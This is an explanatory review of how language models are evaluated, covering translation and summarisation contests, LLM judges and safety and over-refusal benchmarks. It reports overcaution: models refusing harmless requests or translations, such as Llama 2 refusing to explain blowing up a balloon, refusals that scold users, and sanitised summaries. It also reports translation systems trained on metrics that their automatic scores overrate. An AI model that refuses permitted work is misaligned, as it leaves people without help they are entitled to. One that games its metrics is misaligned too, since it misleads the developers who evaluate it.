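Two papers look for reward-model scores that better predict the results of training. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons, and finds that the accuracy of their verdicts only weakly predicts how well a model trained with them performs. A score that also takes the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 with performance on one dataset. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with trained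 models' quality than other benchmarks' scores do. Both results come from the people who proposed the measures, so an independent test would be useful.

### Experts and other languages

Agreement with graduate students and anonymous voters can't show that a model judge is reliable on medical or legal advice. Checking the judge against specialists is expensive, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist.

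One method estimates a model judge's reliability from a small number of expert labels. Several language models, including the judge, score every text, and a program draws 20 random subsets. It keeps the subset in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that on the full set, and experts label only that subset. Compared with labelling a random subset, this reduced the error in the reliability estimates by 18.7% on average, which is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels.

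The method relies on the other models disagreeing with the judge in similar ways to the experts. If every model overlooks the same dangerous drug interaction, their scores won't show that the experts need to see that text. The tests used stories, summaries and medical texts, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for conversations.

There is also little evidence about languages other than English. AlpacaEval uses fairly simple English instructions. The votes collected by Frick and colleagues cover more than 121 languages, but 55% are on English prompts, and GPT-4o's 67.7% agreement is calculated across all languages. A judge that matched 75% of votes in English and 59% in other languages would have about the same overall agreement. Only 338 votes are on Korean prompts, enough to estimate a judge's accuracy in Korean to within about five percentage points at best.

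## Blind human comparisons of finished systems

People can also rate the outputs of finished systems without knowing which system wrote which output. WMT runs such a comparison for translation every year. The 2025 round covered 60 systems: 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organisers added, including GPT-4.1 and public translation services. Programs scored the systems before people did, so the automatic and human rankings can be compared.

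### How WMT25 built its two rankings

The automatic ranking, AutoRank, combines five scores for most language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Command A as LLM judges, xCOMET and MetricX-24 with references, and CometKiwi without them. These scores have different scales, so AutoRank first converts each one:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

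If the median is 70, the best score is 90 and the 25th percentile is 50, a system that scores 80 gets a scaled score of 0.25. AutoRank then averages each system's five scaled scores and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a value equal to the number of systems. The result is a position on a scale rather than a rank. For English–Chinese, for example, the leader had 1.0 and the next systems had 4.0.

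For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words, because nobody had established that the other metrics work in these languages.

People judged only about 18 systems for each language pair because judging every system was too expensive. These were the eight best "constrained" systems by AutoRank, meaning those with public weights and at most 20 billion parameters, plus the best of the remaining systems. This selection can exclude good systems. In Egyptian Arabic, Command A was the last to qualify on its overall AutoRank, yet people placed it third, behind the human translation and GPT-4.1.

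Microsoft, Charles University and the crowd platform Toloka supplied most of the annotators. Cohere's employees judged Italian, although two of Cohere's own Command models were in the test. They ranked the better of these models fifth to seventh. Most annotators used ESA, while professional translators used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. Annotators worked in batches that took about an hour and included outputs from several systems.

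The human ranking orders systems by average score, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is used to check which differences are reliable. The test takes the difference between two systems' scores on each text, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the ranks favour one system. A system's rank range includes its neighbours in the table until one differs significantly from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Algharb and Wenyiil scored 90.3, 90.0 and 89.5 for English–Ukrainian, and all three have the range 1–3. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges don't overlap with those of systems outside the group.

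The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives rare, large errors less weight than the average does. Suppose two systems translate 100 public notices, and system A scores two points higher than system B on 95 of them and 40 points lower on the other five. B's average is 0.1 points higher, but the ranks add up to 4,560 for A and 490 for B, so the test favours A. A city might still prefer B if A's five bad translations told residents that unsafe water was safe to drink.

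The number of clusters also depends on how people annotate. In one comparison in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's annotations put seven of eight systems in one cluster and the eighth in another. A new round of ESA annotation split the same systems into six clusters, and the paper's own protocol split them into seven. Systems in the same cluster may therefore still differ in quality.

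### The system that programs ranked first

Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters, led AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Its developers trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward came from two metrics, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA, and DeepSeek V3 was the judge for GEMBA. AutoRank used a smaller version of XCOMET and ran GEMBA with two other judges, so three of its five scores were closely related to the reward.

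The table shows how human judges rated its translations in the 14 language pairs judged with ESA. The ranks include the human translation where there was one.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2–3 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
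| English–Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4–5 |
| English–Serbian | 92.2 | 94.2 | 2–4 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 4–7 |
| English–Maasai | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

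It came within four points of the best system in the first eight rows, so Kocmi and colleagues' description of its performance as considerably lower than that of the top-rated systems fits only the lower rows. It also tied for first place in English–Korean and was the best constrained system, alone or tied, in ten language pairs. Optimising against metrics did not stop a small model from translating well. But AutoRank had placed it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro almost everywhere, whereas people ranked Gemini first among the machine systems, alone or tied, in 14 of the 16 pairs.

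### Was the training signal to blame?

The organisers say the discrepancy may be due to the training signal, and note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose outputs. Laniqo, for example, chose its outputs with minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation. For English–Czech, it had the second-highest xCOMET score of all systems, but people ranked it 17th to 19th out of 20.

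Among Shy-hunyuan-MT's results, English–Japanese supports this explanation most clearly. The system ranked first by automatic score but only eighth to twelfth in human evaluation, and nothing in the findings suggests that it wrote in the wrong language.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's training probably doesn't explain its failure in Egyptian Arabic. Nine systems scored almost nothing there, probably because they wrote Modern Standard Arabic, and they included a public translation service and two small general-purpose models without that training. The automatic scores below come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. MetricX has its sign reversed, so higher is better in every column.

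| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |

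All three trained metrics ranked these five systems in nearly the opposite order from people. The LLM judges' instructions named the target language, but Command A still gave Algharb its highest score. GPT-4.1 did better, though the gap in its scores was about ten points, compared with more than 70 in the human scores. A metric that can't recognise the dialect would overrate such output even if no system had been trained to optimise it. Such training could still make the problem worse, as the experiments that rewarded MetricX alone showed.

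The training signal can't directly explain the Bhojpuri and Maasai results, because AutoRank used only chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for those languages. In Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on chrF++ and sixth with human raters, but the human scores are too unreliable to conclude much from. In Bhojpuri, SalamandraTA scored slightly lower than Shy-hunyuan-MT on chrF++ (28.2 against 28.8), but human raters gave it 35.7 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 1.7. One guess is that Shy-hunyuan-MT wrote Hindi, which shares a script and many words with Bhojpuri.

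A system that uses automatic metrics can still do well with human judges. Algharb used minimum Bayes risk decoding and quality estimation, and people ranked it first for English–Chinese although its AutoRank was only 4.2.

### The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison

WMT25 did not include a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT from before its reinforcement learning, so the effect of that training is unknown. But it did include both the ordinary Command A and CommandA-WMT, a version adapted for the competition with preference tuning. People judged both versions in eight language pairs. The table gives the six pairs with ESA scores, excluding Maasai.

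| Language pair | AutoRank (lower is better) | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English–Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all six pairs. Human judges also saw improvement in four, but they saw a small decline in German and a collapse in Egyptian Arabic, which a developer who checked only AutoRank would have counted as a success.

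Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimisation, because CommandA-WMT also used minimum Bayes risk decoding and a reasoning step, either of which could have caused some of the gains or losses. Most other comparisons at WMT are between products that differ in nearly every respect, including size, training data and prompts.

### How to read the human scores

A program that predicts translation difficulty from the source text chose the hardest news articles, social media threads and video transcripts for the test. The scores therefore don't measure performance on everyday text.

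Video transcripts were the hardest texts to translate for most languages, probably because speech recognition had introduced errors. Annotators watched the video, so a faithful translation of a wrongly transcribed word counted as wrong. Fiction received the highest scores, but the stories had not gone through the difficulty filter, and an annotator who looks for errors may give a high score to a translation that is correct but dull.

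Human translations reached the top cluster in six of the 15 language pairs that included them. In Icelandic, the human translation beat the best machine translation by about ten points, while in Chinese it ranked 11th to 13th. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations were done by professionals but may not have had the checks that a sworn or published translation gets, and that annotators' tastes may have influenced the results. The results therefore don't show that machines have overtaken careful human translators.

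### WMT26 put every system before people

For 2026 the organisers dropped the automatic filter. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would evaluate every system and that a new contrastive protocol was in preparation. Annotators who see several translations at once have a good reason to check the Spanish notice again if one translation has "from Friday" and another has "until Friday". *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes one team's evaluation system, notes that the effect of the change on the scores was unknown.

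*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed results from the released human scores, which include 102,060 annotations by 383 people and cover 48 systems. In the 16 language pairs studied, human translation from scratch had the highest average. Human post-editing of machine output ranked eighth or second, depending on how the scores were averaged.

The difference arises because each video transcript counts as one item, while a software document can contribute up to 37. Averaging over all items therefore gives software more weight, and speech less, than averaging within each document first. Kanojia and colleagues' entry fell from 13th to 20th of 44 for the same reason. The released data don't show which average is official.

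In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic scorer had given post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of all, and human translations from scratch 13.3. The paper left open whether the scorer was right to rank the edited versions higher. By either average, people preferred the translations from scratch.

Human translations ranked first, but part of their lead over machines could come from having easier languages or texts. They existed for only six of the 16 language pairs, and annotators did not rate every system on the same texts.

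On the texts that Kanojia and colleagues used for comparison, the six strongest systems (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT) differed by only about three points on average. Lumen is apparently the 14-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), which combined training on quality signals with learning from other models. If so, it is another small, specially trained model that people rated almost as highly as far larger ones.

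### What happened when a metric chose the translations

Kanojia and colleagues' entry also tests the use of a metric to choose between translations. They generated up to 26 translations of each document with seven models and mostly chose the one that MetricX-24 scored best, after penalising translations in the wrong language. Without the penalty, the method chose 162 translations in the wrong language.

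Human ratings of the entry depended on which model's translation the metric had selected. When the translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the entry scored within 2.1 points of all six leading systems. When it came from an open model, the entry scored 14 to 17 points below them, and about 24 points below on speech. Gemini's own entry scored about 83 on both groups of texts, so the two groups were equally hard.

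MetricX had rated TranslateGemma, an open translation model, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Kanojia and colleagues point out that developers may have tuned the candidate models on the same family of metrics that was later used to choose between them, which would make this another case of metric interference. A simpler possible explanation is the difference in prompts. TranslateGemma and HY-MT, the two open models selected most often by the metric, ran with their own standard prompts, while the other five received the competition's instructions on style, structure and the like, which annotators took into account. MetricX doesn't measure whether a translation follows instructions, so it would overrate a model that hadn't been given any.

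UvA-MT avoids this problem. According to *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), its LLM judges compare two candidate translations at a time, with the task's instructions in the prompt. UvA-MT was among the six strongest systems, which suggests that automatic selection can work when the judge has the relevant information, though the underlying model also contributed to the result.

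### Human summaries against five current models

Summarisation has no annual contest on this scale. The most thorough recent comparison is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which tested human-written summaries against those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Its five datasets covered very long documents, science news, groups of documents on one topic, multimodal material, and legal texts in 24 languages.

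Three crowd workers assessed each set of six summaries in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six by overall quality. The human summary ranked above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, so although people often preferred the human summaries, the high win rates don't mean the models' summaries were bad.

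LLM judges agreed with the crowd workers. The same five models scored the summaries, each leaving out its own, and rated the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Fang and colleagues found the opposite with much smaller judges, so LLM judges do not always prefer machine-written summaries.

The faithfulness result is harder to trust for very long documents. Agreement between annotators was high, with an alpha of at least 0.7, but people who haven't read a whole document can agree and still miss an invented detail. Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods that split each summary into claims and checked them against outside sources. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, which is evidence that their claims were more often true. These methods did not test whether the summaries kept to the source document.

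### Why earlier studies preferred the models

Several earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred language models' summaries to human-written ones, and concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary. In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the BFPO team), people rated models' news summaries about as highly as those by freelance writers hired to write new references.

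The later models lost, so improvements in the models can't explain the change. Liu and colleagues attribute it to how the earlier studies asked for judgements. They say that when people give only one overall preference, fluent writing can hide missing information. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding about confident wording.

But the study's own results don't fully support the idea that a single overall judgement is enough to make people favour fluent models. The 66% to 90% figures also come from a single judgement, a ranking by overall quality, which should then have favoured the models too. Perhaps scoring informativeness and faithfulness in the same task made people pay more attention to content. A direct test would give the same summaries to two groups, one that only ranked them and one that also scored the four qualities.

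The choice of texts is at least as likely an explanation. Zhang and colleagues studied news, where most of the important information tends to come early. Summarising several documents or a long legal text requires more selection and reorganisation. Liu and colleagues found that models followed the order of the source more closely than people did and compressed the text less, which is probably a bigger disadvantage with such material.

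The quality of the human summaries also matters, as the weak Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments showed. When Liu and colleagues used new human summaries that the models could not have seen in training, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five datasets.

They also argue that earlier checks treated useful background as invention. If a science journalist explains a technical term that the paper doesn't, a check against the source alone counts the explanation as an error. When Liu and colleagues ran such a check, however, human summaries fell below the models' average only on science news, so the argument explains little about the other four datasets. In a summary of the water notice, general advice on storing water should count as an error, however sensible, because a resident might take it for an official instruction.

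The five models also wrote alike, with a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than people. Liu and colleagues suggest that this comes from tendencies in architecture or training that current models share. Preference optimisation may be the cause, since annotators who reward easy reading would push different models towards the same style. But the study didn't include versions of the models without preference optimisation, so the cause could equally be similar training text.

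### Three tasks in one campaign

Translation and summarisation studies usually involve different systems and different raters, so their results can't show whether a model good at one task is also good at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, by Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, combines translation, cross-lingual summarisation (where the summary is in a different language from the source) and open-ended generation in one benchmark covering 30 languages. The benchmark also tests linguistic reasoning and how well models judge other models' answers.

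Average ratings from such a campaign can't show that one task is harder than another, because a rater who gives 6 out of 7 to both a translation and an open-ended answer has applied different standards. Comparing how the models rank on each task is more informative. If a model came second in Lithuanian translation but tenth in Lithuanian open-ended writing, its low rank in writing would probably not be due to poor knowledge of the language. The title of the organisers' paper reports "persistent hurdles" in reasoning, generation and evaluation, which warns against treating a good translation score as proof of general ability in a language.

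## Safety tests and human safety ratings in the three tasks

A system can win a blind comparison and still occasionally produce a dangerous output, because one such output among several hundred hardly changes the average. Researchers use safety tests to look for these outputs directly.

### How a safety benchmark works

A safety benchmark needs a set of prompts, a model's responses to them, a rule for what counts as unsafe, and a person or program to apply the rule. The main result is usually the share of responses judged unsafe.

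A model can reduce that share to zero by refusing every request. Suppose a test contains 100 requests for help with a crime and 100 harmless questions, such as "How do I kill the bacteria in my tap water?" Three invented models might perform as follows.

| Model | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% |
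| Refuses selectively | 4% | 6% |

The first model has a perfect harm score but helps no one, including a resident with contaminated water. Combining the columns into one score can hide this. If the test had 900 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones, a model that refused everything would be right 90% of the time and would outscore a model that handled 88% of both kinds correctly.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on 141 prompts about biological research and adds 15 separate prompts that a model should refuse. The extra prompts can distinguish between two models that each refuse 40 of the research prompts, for example if one refuses all 15 and the other only eight. The pass mark for the extra prompts is 95%, so a model must refuse all 15 to pass. The benchmark also counts a block by the provider's content filter as a refusal, so its results describe the whole service and not only the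 model.

### A hundred people rate the same conversations

People often disagree about whether a response is unsafe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 raters in the United States and dropped 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each rated every conversation, whereas most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation.

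Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the whole rating "unsafe". Under this rule, a chatbot that promotes a brand can get the same label as one that encourages violence. If a rater had a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, and these errors were independent, about 28% of ratings of safe conversations would be labelled "unsafe".

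Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

The experts were in-house staff who write the guidelines for raters, so they may have recognised violations that the crowd missed. Their standards may also have been stricter than the public's. Majority voting probably widened the gap, because a conversation that 40% of people consider unsafe is labelled safe. A panel of three random raters would call such a conversation unsafe about 35% of the time, and a panel of 104 less than 2% of the time. The larger panel gives a more stable label, but the label still doesn't show that 40% of people consider the conversation unsafe.

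Agreement also varied by race and ethnicity. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did, on a measure of inter-annotator agreement. But White raters were the most likely to choose their own group's most common answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. These comparisons measure agreement within each group and don't show which groups rated more strictly. Each group also had only 13 to 25 members. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits affect safety ratings more than others, though they can't fully separate sincere differences of opinion from rater error. A developer could raise its agreement figures by hiring a more uniform group of raters, but it would learn less about how safe other people find the model.

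### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

Researchers test over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023), the best-known set, found that several leading models of the time refused many of them, and attributed this to oversensitivity to particular words. In one configuration, Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, responding that the question was "not meaningful". Changing the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) affected refusals, but not consistently enough to ensure that models were safe without being overcautious.

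OR-Bench is a later test of the same kind. An LLM judge labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026).

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal test sets are close to saturated on the six models it examined. A good score on a set such as XSTest is therefore weak evidence about how a new model handles harder borderline requests.

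A refusal rate also treats all refusals alike. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a paper on easing the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in training, instead uses a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer, through a partial answer, a plain refusal and a refusal that cites policy, to a response that rejects even safe related requests or scolds the user. Scolding may be common, since *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most models justify refusals by appealing to ethics in a way that shifts the blame onto the user.

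Refusal rates do not include requests that people have stopped making. In research by a University of Chicago team, one user of generative AI tools said they had stopped using a tool because they were afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings. Fiction writers in the same research complained about blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories.

### How closely programs match human safety labels

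Developers usually have a classifier or an LLM judge grade the responses, and sometimes check a sample by hand. They often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches in much the same way as alpha:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano labelled responses from two public datasets as safe or unsafe. It matched the human label for 91.9% of 16,422 responses in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% of 11,708 in WildGuardMix. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for WildGuardMix (0.77) than for PKU-SafeRLHF (0.84). From these figures, chance agreement would be about 50% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 70% in WildGuardMix, as would happen if roughly four-fifths of the WildGuardMix responses had the same label. Some mismatches may not be errors, because GPT-5-Nano was following one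 company's policy, which included an extra rule about commitments to assist.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two LLM judges with three people on 80 examples. When grading the reasoning that models write before they answer, a judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time. The study concludes that its judges are a reliable stand-in for people. That may be true, but 80 examples are too few to distinguish a four-point difference from chance.

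An agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss harm or raise false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025) gives a full breakdown for 500 responses from models that accept spoken input.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with the human raters on 90.8% of the responses, and nearly all its errors were false alarms. In each of the 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate instead. The judge seems to have reacted to the topic of the request. It rated 45% of the responses unsafe, compared with 37% for the human raters. Training a model against this judge would teach the model to refuse without explanation.

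False alarms matter even more when harm is rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 98 of the 100 unsafe responses but also flag about 1,360 safe ones. Only about 7% of its flags would be correct. There would probably be fewer false alarms in ordinary conversations than in these, because ordinary conversations contain fewer refusals of dangerous requests.

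Other judges err towards leniency. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by 14 to 1 or 20 to 1, depending on the prompt, and by about 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. Another judge had more false alarms than misses. Developers therefore can't assume a model judge is cautious, and need to check each judge with each prompt.

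A judge may also refuse to score a response. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's safety filter blocked a disproportionate number of the cases that contained violations. If 20 of 100 responses are unsafe and the judge refuses to score ten of those 20, dropping the missing cases lowers the reported unsafe rate from 20% to 11%. In translation, *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) reports that Llama-2-13B, an older model, refused to score about 5% of translations because the source contained swear words. The researchers left these out when they calculated its agreement with people. Most of the swearing expressed anger about an event and was not aimed at anyone.

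### Disagreement about what counts as a refusal

In clear cases, it is easier to judge whether a model has refused than whether it has done harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard, a widely used classifier, with three people on responses to XSTest's 450 prompts. WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time when all three people agreed, but 89.5% of the time when contested responses were included and given the majority label.

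*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller test of 50 responses. A panel of three automatic graders matched the human label on all 39 responses where the annotators were unanimous, but on only six of the other 11. In all five errors, the panel called a response a refusal when most annotators did not.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted 500 responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and agreed least on partial refusals. Agreement was 49% for partial refusals, 79% for compliance and 97% for refusals. Overall agreement was still about 96% because 86% of the responses were refusals.

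Some tests give uncertain cases their own label. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which evaluates seven safety classifiers on questions and answers in Chinese, includes the label "disputed". Where a classifier can choose this label, the paper reports its results twice, counting disputed cases once as safe and once as unsafe. If a classifier called 20 of 100 answers unsafe and 15 disputed, the reported unsafe share would be 20% or 35%. The test excludes cases from its scores when the reference label is "disputed", which probably makes the classifiers look better. Model judges also helped produce the reference labels, so a good score partly means agreement with other models.

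### Toxic source texts

A faithful translation or summary of a hateful text may itself be hateful, and would then fail a safety rule designed for dialogue, where the output does not have to match a source text.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's report on a translation model, sets a different standard. A general translation system should translate any source adequately, including language people may regard as toxic, but should not add toxicity of its own. Researchers therefore measure added toxicity, the increase in toxicity from source to translation. The table applies this to an invented court interpreter.

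| What the witness said | Translation | Toxicity of the translation | Added toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A threat | The same threat | High | None |
| A neutral remark | A threat | High | High |
| A threat | A neutral remark | Low | None |

A classifier given only the translation would flag the first row, even though the translation is correct. Measuring added toxicity avoids this mistake, but it doesn't detect the error in the third row, where the translation omits a threat from the evidence.

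*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) measured added toxicity in more than 472,000 English sentences about people from many demographic groups, translated into 164 languages. The rate ranged from 0% to 5% depending on the language. Languages with little training data tended to have the highest rates, and sentences about sexual orientation, gender and disability were among those most affected. People checked translations in eight directions and confirmed the added toxicity.

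The study also estimated how much each translation drew on its source. This estimate was significantly correlated with toxicity in 84% of the languages, which suggests that much of the toxicity came from the model inventing text.

*Seamless* (2023) describes the detectors that Meta's researchers later built for speech as well as text. In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) used a detector to find and reduce added toxicity during translation. They removed between 25% and 95% of it, depending on the type of text or speech, and report that translation quality did not suffer. If a team uses the same detector to measure the remaining toxicity, metric interference can make the result look better than it is.

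*Omnilingual MT* (2026) corrects for classifiers that score some languages as more toxic than others. It subtracts the classifier's average score for harmless sentences in a language from the score of each sentence in that language. Suppose a source sentence scores −4 in a language where harmless text averages −5, and its translation scores −1 in a language where the average is −3. The corrected scores are 1 and 2, so the added toxicity is 1. The system flags the translation if this increase reaches the threshold for that language pair.

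Flagging rates stayed below 1.5% for every system tested across 207 languages. The texts and the detector differed from those used in 2022, so this doesn't prove that translation has become safer since then. The test sentences came from the dataset that supplied the baselines and thresholds, which may have kept the rates low. None of those sentences was toxic, so the test could not detect a system that removes threats or insults.

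*No Language Left Behind* lists other catastrophic mistranslations, including wrong names, numbers and genders and reversed meanings. A toxicity detector does not catch these. If a Spanish witness says that "la doctora" gave her the tablets and the English translation says "he", the court may look for the wrong doctor, even though nothing in the sentence is offensive. The WMT25 challenge sets also showed systematic gender bias in translation metrics, so a metric may not penalise such an error.

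### OpenAI's rule on text that the user supplies

OpenAI (2025) publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Under the spec, a model should comply when a user asks it to translate, summarise, paraphrase or classify text that the user has provided, even if the output would normally be off limits as restricted or sensitive content. For example, if a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, the model should translate the question.

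The exception applies only when everything in the output comes from the user's text, so the model should not add new disallowed material, guess at missing parts or correct instructions that are meant to cause harm. The user has to paste or upload the text; a link or title is not enough. The rule covers only information, so calling a prohibited action a "translation" does not make it acceptable. Other policies still apply. The blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version banned sexual content involving minors even when the user had supplied the text.

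OpenAI mainly argues that someone who already has a text gains little from a new version of it. This is convincing for grammar correction but weaker for translation, since a person who can't read the original gains a lot. OpenAI adds that many other tools can translate and that content moderators, among others, have legitimate reasons to process such material.

This wording dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the rule, though both updates included minor edits. The rule is also a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It tests them with a suite that Guo and Wolfe (2026) released alongside that article in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The suite uses a small number of examples to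 cover as much of the Spec as possible, so it is better suited to finding broad problems than to estimating how often a model refuses to translate a witness statement.

### Refusals to translate and summarise

Under a rule like OpenAI's, most refusals to translate are failures. *MultiSlav* reports low refusal rates, but a manual review of every blocked sentence found that all of them touched on subjects such as racial stereotyping, sexual content, killing, drugs or explosives. A refusal rate averaged over ordinary sentences is therefore a poor guide for a newspaper that translates crime reports, because those reports cover some of the same subjects.

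*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 declined to translate one phrase into Russian because it contained profanity, and another text because it might be a copyrighted quotation or song lyric. Some models also failed to translate for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a segment contained only a link or too little context, so counting every missing translation as over-refusal would overstate how often over-refusal occurs.

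The refusal detector can also be wrong. *Translate, then Detect* used a classifier to count refusals and had people check its decisions. In Malayalam and Levantine Arabic, the classifier flagged some responses from the model fine-tuned on translation as refusals, but none were.

Researchers have also reported that a model may refuse content in one task and accept the same content in another. A low over-refusal rate in dialogue therefore does not guarantee that the model will summarise a violent court judgment.

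Sanitising is harder to count than refusal. For example, a summary might say that a defendant "behaved inappropriately" when the court judgment describes an assault. This is a kind of partial refusal, and annotators agreed on that category only about half the time.

### Harms that scores and preferences both miss

The sanitised summary could do well on every measure discussed so far. A toxicity classifier would not flag it as offensive, and a refusal detector would probably count it as a normal answer. Annotators who had not read the judgment closely might even prefer it, because it is less unpleasant to read.

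Safety tests and human raters can also miss bad advice given in reply to a harmless question. If an assistant tells the resident to heat tap water for ten seconds before drinking it, an over-refusal test counts the reply as a success because the model answered. A harm test built from dangerous requests would not include the question. A rater who doesn't know how long water has to boil may like the answer, particularly if it sounds confident. Raters need the relevant knowledge to find this kind of error, as they do for clinical harm.

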